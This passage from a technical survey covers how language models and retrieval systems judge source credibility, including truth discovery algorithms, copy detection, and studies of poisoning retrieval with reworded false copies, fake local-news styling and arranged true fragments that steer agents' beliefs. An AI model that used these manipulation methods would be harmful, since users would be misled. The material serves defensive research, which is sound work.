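A language model can rate any site in seconds, including those that no service has reviewed. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models identified 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, 33% of which GPT-4o mini rated unreliable. Their ratings also differed for sites that MBFC rates as medium credibility. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rated about half of them unreliable.

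Two of the models often gave "local news" as a reason to trust a site, which suggests that people could fool them by making a site look like a local newspaper. MBFC has documented more than 1,000 sites from political networks that often imitate local papers without doing original reporting.

Asking several models doesn't solve this problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated outlets by name. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with experts' ratings, so the models seem to share errors. The larger models generally declined to rate little-known outlets, which is sensible but leaves many of the same gaps as the human ratings.

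Eldifrawi and colleagues also tested a much newer model, GPT-5.5, on 60 sites, half of them new. Working from its own knowledge, it matched MBFC's high, medium or low credibility rating 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A model's opinion of an outlet can also affect how it reads an article. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of news articles, changed only the name at the top, and asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". They measured the answer as

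credibility = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

where 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average ranged from +6.32 with the name of *The New York Times* to −4.59 with that of the *National Enquirer*. If only "yes" and "no" count, these correspond to probabilities of "yes" of over 99% and about 1%. The order of the eight outlets was close to MBFC's, although the model thought better of the *Daily Mail* than MBFC does.

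Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The poorly sourced version still averaged +1.58, or about 83% "yes", under a respected outlet's name, while the well-sourced version averaged −1.00, or about 27% "yes", under a low-rated outlet's name. Overall, the outlet's name had 1.79 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. The name had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models, the web address alone did in four, and an author's byline did in none.

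The question was about the news source, so it was reasonable for the models to consider the outlet. But the result could cause trouble in a product that treats the answer as a judgment of the evidence. The model could recognize good sourcing when asked about it directly, and an instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's advantage by 89%. All seven models had at most about 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

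One practical approach is to hide the outlet's name while the model assesses the article, then add the outlet's rating as separate evidence. Otherwise, the outlet's reputation may count twice, once through the rating and once through the model's own opinion of the outlet. Hiding the name would also help against fakes, since anyone can paste a respected logo onto a page.

### Choosing what to rate

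An outlet's rating is easy to look up and works best for ordinary news reports from a site with a long record. It works less well for sites with many unconnected authors, such as forums, blogging platforms and pages of outside contributors. For these, the author's record is more informative, if the system can identify the author. An article that differs from the rest of the site, such as an advertisement, needs its own assessment. Lin and colleagues note that even low-quality sites often republish reports from better ones such as the Associated Press.

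Rating articles by hand takes a lot of work. Ad Fontes Media's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* states that its analysts had rated 82,300 articles and episodes by December 2024. That is an average of only about 20 per website, publication, podcast and TV show in its collection.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested whether software could rate a site from its articles alone. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, divided equally among MBFC's three credibility levels. A language model, Llama 3.3, checked each article against evidence from Google searches and looked for propaganda, political bias and a deceptive title. It was not given the site's name. A decision tree, a simple classifier based on a series of yes-or-no questions, then combined the results.

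The system gave recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

The system matched MBFC's ratings 88.4% of the time, or 83.4% without the weights. On the 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, it matched 92% of the ratings, compared with 55.7% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favors the system because only its classifier had trained on MBFC's ratings. The two most useful signals were the share of articles that were factual and the share that were free of propaganda. Page design contributed nothing, and popularity contributed almost nothing.

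The system's mistakes came from having too few articles. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The formula gives the new article a weight of 1 and each old one a weight of 0.1, so the new article accounts for 1/1.4, or 71%, of the total. The model misclassified that article as factual, which raised the site from medium to high credibility. The data contained only one article from Fox News, which MBFC rates low. That article was neutral and accurate, so the system gave the outlet a high rating. The researchers found no mistakes on sites with eight or more articles in the test batch they examined, and they recommend using more than eight recent articles per site.

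Whatever the site's rating, a system should check the claim itself when an error could do harm, when the source has an interest in the answer, or when sources disagree. For example, if a highly rated newspaper describes a drug's side effects, the system should still find the trial results.

### A record for the article about eating rocks

*The Onion*'s article about eating rocks, which ResFrac copied onto its company website, shows how much evidence can disappear when someone republishes a page.

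| Signal | On *The Onion*'s website | On ResFrac's website |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet rating | A satire label under NewsGuard's rules | Probably none, since ResFrac isn't a news outlet |
| Name and logo | A famous satirical newspaper | A geology software company |
| Domain history | Years of satire | A genuine company |
| Other pages on the site | More jokes | Serious technical material |
| Link to the original | Not needed | Below the text |
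| Wording of the article | Suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter | Unchanged |

Only the last two signals help assess the copy. The others describe ResFrac rather than the article. A rating based on a sample of the site's articles would have the same problem, since most of the sample would be serious.

The link is the most useful clue, but a program that extracts only the main text may discard it. The system could then look for the earliest copy by searching for an unusual sentence from the article. A signed record might also have helped, although the method for signing text is newer than this article. If *The Onion* had signed the text and ResFrac had pasted all of it, the record could have been copied too, in invisible characters. It would have identified *The Onion* as the publisher, but the system would still have needed to look up what kind of publication that is.

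The finished record could contain these entries:

- Publisher of this copy: ResFrac, a geology software company. Unrated.
- Original publisher: *The Onion*, found through the link below the text.
- Genre: satire, based on the original publisher.
- Signed provenance record: none found.
- Independent support for eating rocks: none found.

This record contains enough information for a model to tell the user that the advice is a joke, though the model may need training to use it well.

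## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Most websites have no rating, but a system can compare their claims with those on other sites. Truth discovery methods use these comparisons to estimate which sources are reliable and which claims are true. They consider a source reliable if its claims are probably true, which in turn depends on whether reliable sources make those claims. Because of this circularity, the system starts with a guess about how reliable each source is, uses it to choose the most likely answers, uses those answers to improve the guess, and repeats.

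In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene used a similar method on the judgments of doctors who disagreed about the same patients. Yin, Han and Yu applied the idea to conflicting websites in 2007 with a method called TruthFinder. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes many later variations.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google researchers tested this idea in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), using 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the method estimated the two kinds of error separately. Otherwise, a page that correctly gave Obama's nationality as "USA" would lose credit whenever the software misread it as "Kenya".

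The researchers compared the resulting scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. They manually checked 100 random sites with trust scores above 0.9 out of 1 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. An obscure site can therefore earn a good trust score by being accurate, which wouldn't help it in a system based on popularity.

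Most of the high-scoring sites that failed the check stated too many trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films could earn a high score by stating that each film is in Hindi.

### The RA-RAG algorithm

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted truth discovery to language models in a system called RA-RAG. It has *N* sources and a set of test questions based on their documents, such as "What causes COVID-19?" For each question *j*, the model reads documents from one source *i* at a time and gives an answer, *y*ᵢⱼ. If the source has nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know". Other programs filter out answers that the documents don't support and group together answers with the same meaning. The system then estimates the sources' reliability:

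1. Give every source a weight *v*ᵢ of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer. The answer with the highest total is the winner, *ŷ*ⱼ.
3. Calculate each source's reliability, *w*ᵢ, as the share of its answers that match the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
4. Rescale the weights: *v*ᵢ = *N* × *w*ᵢ − 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

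Rescaling increases the differences between sources. A source that picks at random from *N* possible answers is right about 1/*N* of the time and gets a weight of zero. A source that does worse gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

A small table of birthplaces from Li and colleagues can serve as an example. In round 1, the three sources have equal votes, so Gandhi's birthplace is a three-way tie. Suppose the system happens to choose Porbandar, which is correct.

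| Person | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Round 1 winner | Round 2 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia | Virginia |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Porbandar (tie) | Porbandar |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya | Hawaii |
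| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York | New York |

After round 1, the sources match the winners on two, five and four of the six questions. Their new weights are 3 × 2/6 − 1 = 0, 3 × 5/6 − 1 = 1.5 and 3 × 4/6 − 1 = 1. In round 2, Hawaii gets 1.5 and Kenya gets 0 + 1 = 1, so Hawaii, the correct answer, wins even though only one source gave it. The weights then become −0.5, 2 and 0.5, and further rounds change none of the answers.

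If the system had chosen Mumbai instead, Source 3 would have received the weight of 1.5. The algorithm would then have settled on Maryland for Washington and Kenya for Obama, and given Source 3 the maximum score. Source 1 agrees once with each of Sources 2 and 3, which agree with each other three times. Because this pattern is symmetrical, agreement alone cannot show whether Source 2 or Source 3 is more reliable. Knowing one correct answer, such as Gandhi's birthplace, is enough to decide between them.

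### When one source should outweigh three

If a question has two possible answers, both equally likely at the outset, and sources make mistakes independently, the ideal weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is its log-odds:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so three of them have a combined weight of 1.22. If all three disagree with the better source, a majority vote picks their answer, but the better source's answer is about 2.7 times as likely to be true (a probability of 73%). At least six of the weaker sources would have to agree to outweigh it.

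The calculation changes when a question has more possible false answers. In Dong and colleagues' model, a source's errors are spread evenly over *n* false answers, and its weight becomes ln(*n* × *p* / (1 − *p*)). With nine false answers, the better source has a weight of 4.39 and the three weaker ones have a total of 7.81. The answer the weaker sources share is then about 30 times as likely as the better source's, because three sources would rarely pick the same false answer by chance. This is why agreement on an exact date is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, as long as no source copied.

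RA-RAG's simpler weights can give the wrong result here. With these four sources and *N* = 4, the better source gets a weight of 2.6 and the other three get a combined 4.2, even on a yes-or-no question. Hwang and colleagues note that *N* is the largest possible number of different answers and that developers can set it lower. Setting it to 2 gives the better source 0.8 and the other three a combined 0.6, which restores the right result.

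### RA-RAG compared with plain voting

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. In the hardest test, each of nine sources had material on about 60% of the questions. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that people had typed into Google:

| Bad sources (out of 9) | Correct with plain voting | Correct with RA-RAG | Correct if the true reliabilities are known |
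|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The method works even though seven of the nine sources are bad, because each bad source chose at random from nine false answers. On an average question, the true answer would get about 1.5 votes and each false answer about 0.4. If the bad sources had all given the same false answer, it would have had about 3.8 votes, and the first round would have favored the bad sources. The test is therefore a reasonable model of many careless websites, but not of a coordinated network like Pravda.

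The method is also practical with many sources. RA-RAG can limit itself to the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o mini, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In a second test, the researchers estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. For each claim, GPT-4o mini used up to 20 Google News results to assess whether the claim was true.

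| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Actual share true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but the politicians' claims and the verdicts behind the "actual" figures both came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. News results may well have reported those verdicts, which would make the task easier. PolitiFact also chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the figures don't describe everything the two politicians say. The X account is probably a better guide to how the method handles new claims, and the model misjudged about one in five of the claims from that account.

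### Scoring documents instead of sources

RA-RAG needs several answers from a source before it can estimate its reliability. CrEst, which Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, developed, needs only the documents retrieved for the current question. Like a retriever, it turns each document into a list of numbers, and it then measures the distances between them. It assumes that an ideal true document exists somewhere among them. For documents A, B and C, it estimates A's squared distance from this ideal as

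½ × (AB + AC − BC)

where AB is the squared distance between A and B, and so on. A document's credibility is 1 divided by the result. If AB is 2 and the other two are 6, then A and B are each at 1 from the ideal document and C is at 5, so A and B score 1 and C scores 0.2.

The system can then label each document's credibility as low, medium or high, or reduce the model's attention to documents with low scores. The labels raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, by 2 to 7 percentage points on four sets of questions. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 49% to 70% on one set but fell from 27% to 23% on another.

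Documents can be similar in meaning and still disagree. Two notices that differ only in whether the deadline is Friday or Monday would count as very similar. When Adila and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a similar word in more and more documents, the altered documents became harder to tell from the others. They acknowledge that CrEst can fail if more than half of the documents are unreliable, which they consider rare. This may be rare on average, but one should expect it in a data void or after deliberate flooding.

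### Other ways to use reliability in retrieval

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks for disagreement more directly. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model tests every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, and prefers those that rank higher in the search results. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) points out that this method assumes a document's rank, or some other weight, is some indication of its quality. If a false page ranked first, that assumption would lead the system to favor it.

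*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into single facts and uses a language model to score the credibility of each one, instead of relying on agreement between sources. This can catch one false sentence in an otherwise good document, and it beat existing methods on three sets of questions with planted misinformation. But Hwang and colleagues object to an earlier method of this kind because systems retrieve documents precisely to supply information the model lacks. A model therefore has little basis for judging yesterday's news, even though it can easily reject a false claim about a famous person.

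A system can also learn from its mistakes. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, raise a source's score when it contributes to a correct answer and lower it when the answer is wrong. The size of the change depends on how much the source's document influenced the answer. They then rank documents by

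(1 − *α*) × relevance + *α* × reliability

where *α* sets how much reliability counts. With six simulated sources of varying quality, this improved performance by 10.7% over a system that treated them alike. In ordinary use, though, the feedback would come from users, who often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a stricter method, multiplying relevance by reliability instead of adding them. Suppose page A scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for reliability, while page B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If *α* is 0.2, adding gives both pages 0.74, while multiplying gives A 0.09 and B 0.63. Multiplication is safer against spam that closely matches the query, but it also does more damage when a reliability score is wrong.

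A system using any of these rankings can give a single answer, explain the disagreement between sources or abstain. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) estimates how much the sources conflict and then chooses one of these responses.

### How estimates from agreement go wrong

When all sources start with equal weight, the first round is a majority vote. If most sources are unreliable, that vote can be wrong, and later rounds can entrench its mistakes. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this problem with 13 AI agents that answered multiple-choice questions. Six were versions of one weak model and often agreed with one another, so older truth discovery methods rated them as the most reliable and did worse than a plain majority vote.

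Knowing the correct answers to some questions helps a great deal. On three of the four sets of questions, using 20 known answers to choose the single best agent was more accurate than every method of combining agents. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the sources' starting scores, which reduced the average squared error of their estimates from 0.105 to 0.054. This probably overstates the benefit, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers for the test.

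**Reliability varies by topic.** A magazine might be right about music 95% of the time and about politics 40% of the time. If 90 of 100 test questions are about music, it will score about 90% overall, which gives its political claims far too much weight. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts RA-RAG's single score per source with methods that learn which source to use for which question. Li and colleagues describe methods that treat one website as several sources and score each separately, but each score is then estimated from fewer claims.

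**Too few claims overlap.** In Google's data, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts. If a source gets four out of five facts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. Dong and colleagues therefore combined pages from the same site when individual pages had too little data, though this mixed topics and authors.

Another problem with RA-RAG is that a source gets full credit for any question that only it answers, because its answer wins automatically. A site that made only claims found nowhere else, like Thomas Germain's hot-dog page, would get a perfect score. A simple remedy is to count only questions that at least two sources have answered, and to treat a source with too few of these as unrated.

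**A source builds a good record before deceiving.** Trivial facts make this cheap, since a site can copy thousands of true statements from an encyclopedia. If it publishes 1,000 true claims and then 100 false ones, its average is still 91%. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) uses a score that gives recent documents more influence:

new score = *β* × old score + (1 − *β*) × average credibility of the latest documents

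If *β* is 0.9 and a source with a score of 0.95 starts publishing only falsehoods, its score takes seven updates to fall below 0.5. If *β* is 0.5, it takes one update, but an honest source's score would fall just as far after one bad batch. The formula also works only if something else detects that the new documents are false. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker who takes over a reliable account immediately inherits the account's good record, and RA-RAG wouldn't detect the change until its next periodic update.

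## Telling independent reports from copies

Adding up the weights of agreeing sources works only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a news agency that is right 80% of the time reports that a bridge closed on Friday, and two newspapers reprint the story. A local reporter who is right 90% of the time writes that the bridge stayed open. A system that treats the agency's story and its two reprints as separate reports gives each a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Their total weight is 4.16, compared with 2.20 for the local reporter, so the system calculates an 88% chance that the bridge closed. But if it counts the agency's story only once, because the newspapers just repeated it, the weight is 1.39 and the chance that the bridge stayed open is 69%.

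A reprint still carries a little information if editors reject some false stories. If each newspaper prints every true story it receives and independently rejects a share *c* of the false ones, each reprint adds ln(1 / (1 − *c*)) to the log-odds that the story is true. That is only 0.11 if *c* is 10%. The two reprints would change the result only if each newspaper rejected more than a third of the agency's false stories, which seems unlikely for papers that print agency stories unchanged.

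It's often impossible to tell from reports alone whether they are independent. Two reports may agree because both authors saw the same event, or because one read the other's work. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after the attack in which one person poses as many, formally proves that the reports by themselves cannot settle this. Without other evidence about where the reports came from, a system has to guess.

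### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019. Software linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of the full collection and left out many articles' copies. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

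The researchers then sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked some of them.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| The outlets have the same owner and share content | 40 |
| Syndication, such as a licensed column | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
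| One outlet republishes articles from others | 1 |
| Not copies: the software matched shared text such as a login page | 27 |

A system that looked only for agency credits could miss more than half of the 123 real copies. The articles predate ChatGPT, so the figures don't cover the AI-written copies that Lily Ray described.

### Whether models discount copies

Metales and colleagues also tested how copies affect four language models. They wrote one-sentence reports about invented people, such as one that a Ta Tasken was born in Lima, and put the names of invented outlets on them. The models had to say whether each claim was true. These are the shares of 80 false claims that they accepted:

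| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three copies and a table of their origins | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The models couldn't have known which claims were true, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. But copies add no evidence, so a model that knows three reports share a source should treat them as one report. None of the four models did this reliably. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note consistently, and it overreacted. It had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report, but with the note it accepted no claims, true or false. When the researchers let it answer "unsure", it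 did so for every claim with the note, which is the best answer here.

Llama 3.2 seems to have relied on the number of outlets. It accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three different outlets, but none when all three came from the same outlet.

Notes about origins can also be wrong. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, so someone could discredit an honest story by calling it a copy. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even an unconfirmed claim about a source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence. A product should therefore establish origins itself where it can, rather than rely on statements in the pages it is judging.

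These four models are well behind the best of late 2026. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) used medical research to find a related fault in a newer model, GPT-5.5. A single clinical trial often leads to several papers. For example, the STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab produced a main report and a later analysis. A separate trial, ARISE, tested the same drug. When asked which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the evidence in separate conversations, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It did the same for an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

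To fix this, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In each of two further topics, this reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the independent trial. The experiment covers only a few topics, and the instruction helped some other models less. The method also depends on knowing which trial each paper came from, and news stories have no equivalent of a medical trial's registration number.

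### How copy detectors work

Without such numbers, a system has to infer copying from the articles. Metales and colleagues used a standard method to find reprints:

1. Take the first 2,000 characters of each article and list every run of five consecutive words.
2. Define the similarity of two articles as the number of runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either.
3. Shorten each list, because 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs. A hash function turns every run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. It repeats this with 64 different functions. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the share of the 64 numbers that match is a good estimate of it.
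4. Compare only articles that have some of these numbers in common, and link pairs from different outlets with a similarity of at least 0.6.
5. Join the links into chains. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one chain.

Cutting the end of an article removes only some of its runs of words, but changing every fifth word breaks all of them. The detector found 92% of reprints after the researchers had edited them as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. It found none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

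To find these, the researchers looked for new information. A reporter who covers an event separately will usually have another witness or figure, while a model that rewords an article tends to keep its names and numbers. The test collects the names, dates, amounts and quotations in each article and calculates

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

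If the later article has ten items and two are new, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy.

| Later article | Share the test called a copy |
|---|---|
| Reworded by phi4 | 91% |
| Reworded by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Reworded by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Reworded by phi4, with invented details added | 74% |
| Written by a journalist from the same source as the earlier one | 17% |
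| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The 17% is the most important weakness, because journalists who rework a press release or an agency story usually add names and figures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would find 30% of these articles, but it would also mislabel 5% of the independent reports as copies. Overlapping word runs separated the two groups better, because some journalists keep long passages of the original. A lower cut-off in the first detector might therefore find more of these articles.

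The novelty test also doesn't account for what the articles claim, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" count as containing the same items. Comparing articles by meaning doesn't easily solve this, because the models that do so rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original as reworded copies.

When two sources have made many claims, shared mistakes are another clue that one copied the other. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten false answers. If they work independently, they will give the same false answer to 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%, of questions. If one copies everything from the other, they will do so on 20%, 50 times as often. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of copying, since they occur on 80% of questions with copying and 64% without. To use this clue, the system must already know which answers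 are wrong.

### Showing the model one report per chain

Once a system has found the chains, it can show the model only the earliest report from each. Metales and colleagues tried this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 articles, most of them real and the rest reworded by phi4. They ran both detectors and asked phi4 and Llama 3.2 which claims to accept.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
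|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two sources that collude | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result for reprints is too favorable because the researchers used chains that the same detector had already found. In an earlier simulation with a 92% detection rate, phi4's acceptance of these claims fell only from 57% to 33%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63% to 47%. A single missed copy looks like a second source. If the detector misses each copy independently, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so a propagandist benefits from publishing more copies. In practice, the misses clustered. Among 20 sets of ten reworded articles, the detectors missed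 at least one copy in 15% of sets, compared with 46% if the misses had been independent.

The last row of the table shows that removing the copies also led the models to accept fewer true claims. The drop was slight for phi4, but Llama 3.2 no longer accepted about 30% of the true claims it had accepted before. Repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones, and removing the copies took away that influence without adding better evidence for the true ones.

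A rule that simply requires several independent sources can perform poorly. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which claims a team of AI agents should save for all its members to use. With agents built on Claude Opus 5, rules that discounted copies admitted 25% of false claims and only 11% of true ones, probably because many true claims had a single source while some reworded copies were counted as independent sources. A rule that accepted uncontradicted claims from authoritative types of source did better, admitting 12% of false claims and 35% of true ones. However, the scenarios were invented, and each source's type was already labelled.

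### Research agents and "evidence laundering"

Because a search agent finds its own evidence, copies can affect which pages it sees. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which deep research agents treated reworded copies of one false claim as independent support for it. Zhou and colleagues called this problem "evidence laundering" and reduced it with a provenance filter that merges pages built on the same outline.

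Yang and colleagues then tested this filter on copies that had no common outline. They added eight of them to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the correct answer in place. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously got right. The filter didn't help (59.4%), and neither did deleting near-duplicates. TrustRAG, a method that groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, lowered the rate to 22.8%, but it also discarded honest copies of the correct passage.

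Filters only work on pages the agent has already retrieved, and the copies had taken the top places in the search results. On questions the model had first answered correctly, it found the correct passage 53% of the time with one copy and 20% with eight. With eight copies, it switched to the false answer in 31% of cases when it had found the correct passage and 70% when it hadn't. An agent therefore also has to search past the copies, which developers can train it to do.

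*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research agents keep a searchable record of the evidence for and against each claim. If the record also included the origin of each page, a reader could see when, for example, five citations all came from one press release.

### Sources that collude without copying

Two outlets can agree on a false story and each write its own version, with different names and quotations. Copy detectors can't catch this because neither outlet copied the other. In the test by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted any claim with two separate chains accepted 99% of these false claims and only 50% of true ones. The researchers suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they share unusual errors. Investigators expose networks like Pravda the same way, but this requires information that isn't in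 the articles.

Coordinated sources can mislead without lying. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used a language model to arrange true fragments into social media posts that would suggest a rumor without stating it. One set of posts, about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. The model that read them concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts had established.

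The test covered 1,090 rumors, and 12 of the 14 models accepted them more than 65% of the time. A majority vote among five agents still accepted over half of the rumors. The agents had all read the same posts and could make the same unsupported inference, so their votes were not independent. A program that checked whether any single post directly supported the rumor improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Such a check may also reject sound conclusions that depend on combining two posts.

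### True stories with a single source

Many true stories reach the public through one reporter and hundreds of reprints, and a strict rule requiring two independent sources rejects them. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, 80% of true claims had only one independent source, and a two-source rule accepted 22% of true claims.

An AI system should count a syndicated story once and give it the weight its original source deserves. If a news agency is right 95% of the time on this kind of story, its report has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Two independent sources that contradict it, each right 80% of the time, have a combined weight of 2.77, so the system should slightly favor the agency's story, however many newspapers carry it.

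A system can judge a copied story by its original source only if it can identify that source and has some record of its accuracy. The earliest article may not be the original, because two newspapers may have summarized the same press release before a third copied one of them. An agency credit or a link is better evidence of the origin than the publication date. If the system finds an agency credit, it can name the agency in its answer instead of saying that fifty newspapers have confirmed the story.

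## Training a model to judge sources

A pipeline can flag that fifty articles share one origin, or that a website has a poor record, but the model still has to use that information. Many models don't, even when they can identify the better source. Better prompts help only partly, so researchers have also tried fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Teaching a model to use credibility labels

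Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, made an early attempt, which they called credibility-aware generation. They had found that models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of credibility labels placed in front of documents. They trained models to use them as follows:

1. They collected about 15,000 examples from existing sets of questions, reading exercises and dialogues, each with retrieved documents.
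2. A retriever scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and the researchers converted the scores into high, medium and low credibility.
3. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took the labels into account. It already had the answer, so it only had to justify it.
4. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write such explanations from the question and the labelled documents.

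One test used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. In its hardest version, three quarters of the articles supplied with each question were fakes written by language models.

| Model | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B after training | – | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B after training | – | 61.3% |

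Not all of the improvement came from learning to use labels. LLaMA-2-7B scored 38.3% on the labelled test after fine-tuning on the same questions without labels or explanations.

In the training data, a "credible" document was just a relevant one. The tests used a broader definition, with each quality graded from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

credibility = the lower of source reliability and (relevance − a penalty for age)

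A highly relevant, recent article from an unreliable source would therefore score 1. The models had never seen labels based on source reliability, but they had learned to rely less on anything marked "low", and they did the same in the news test.

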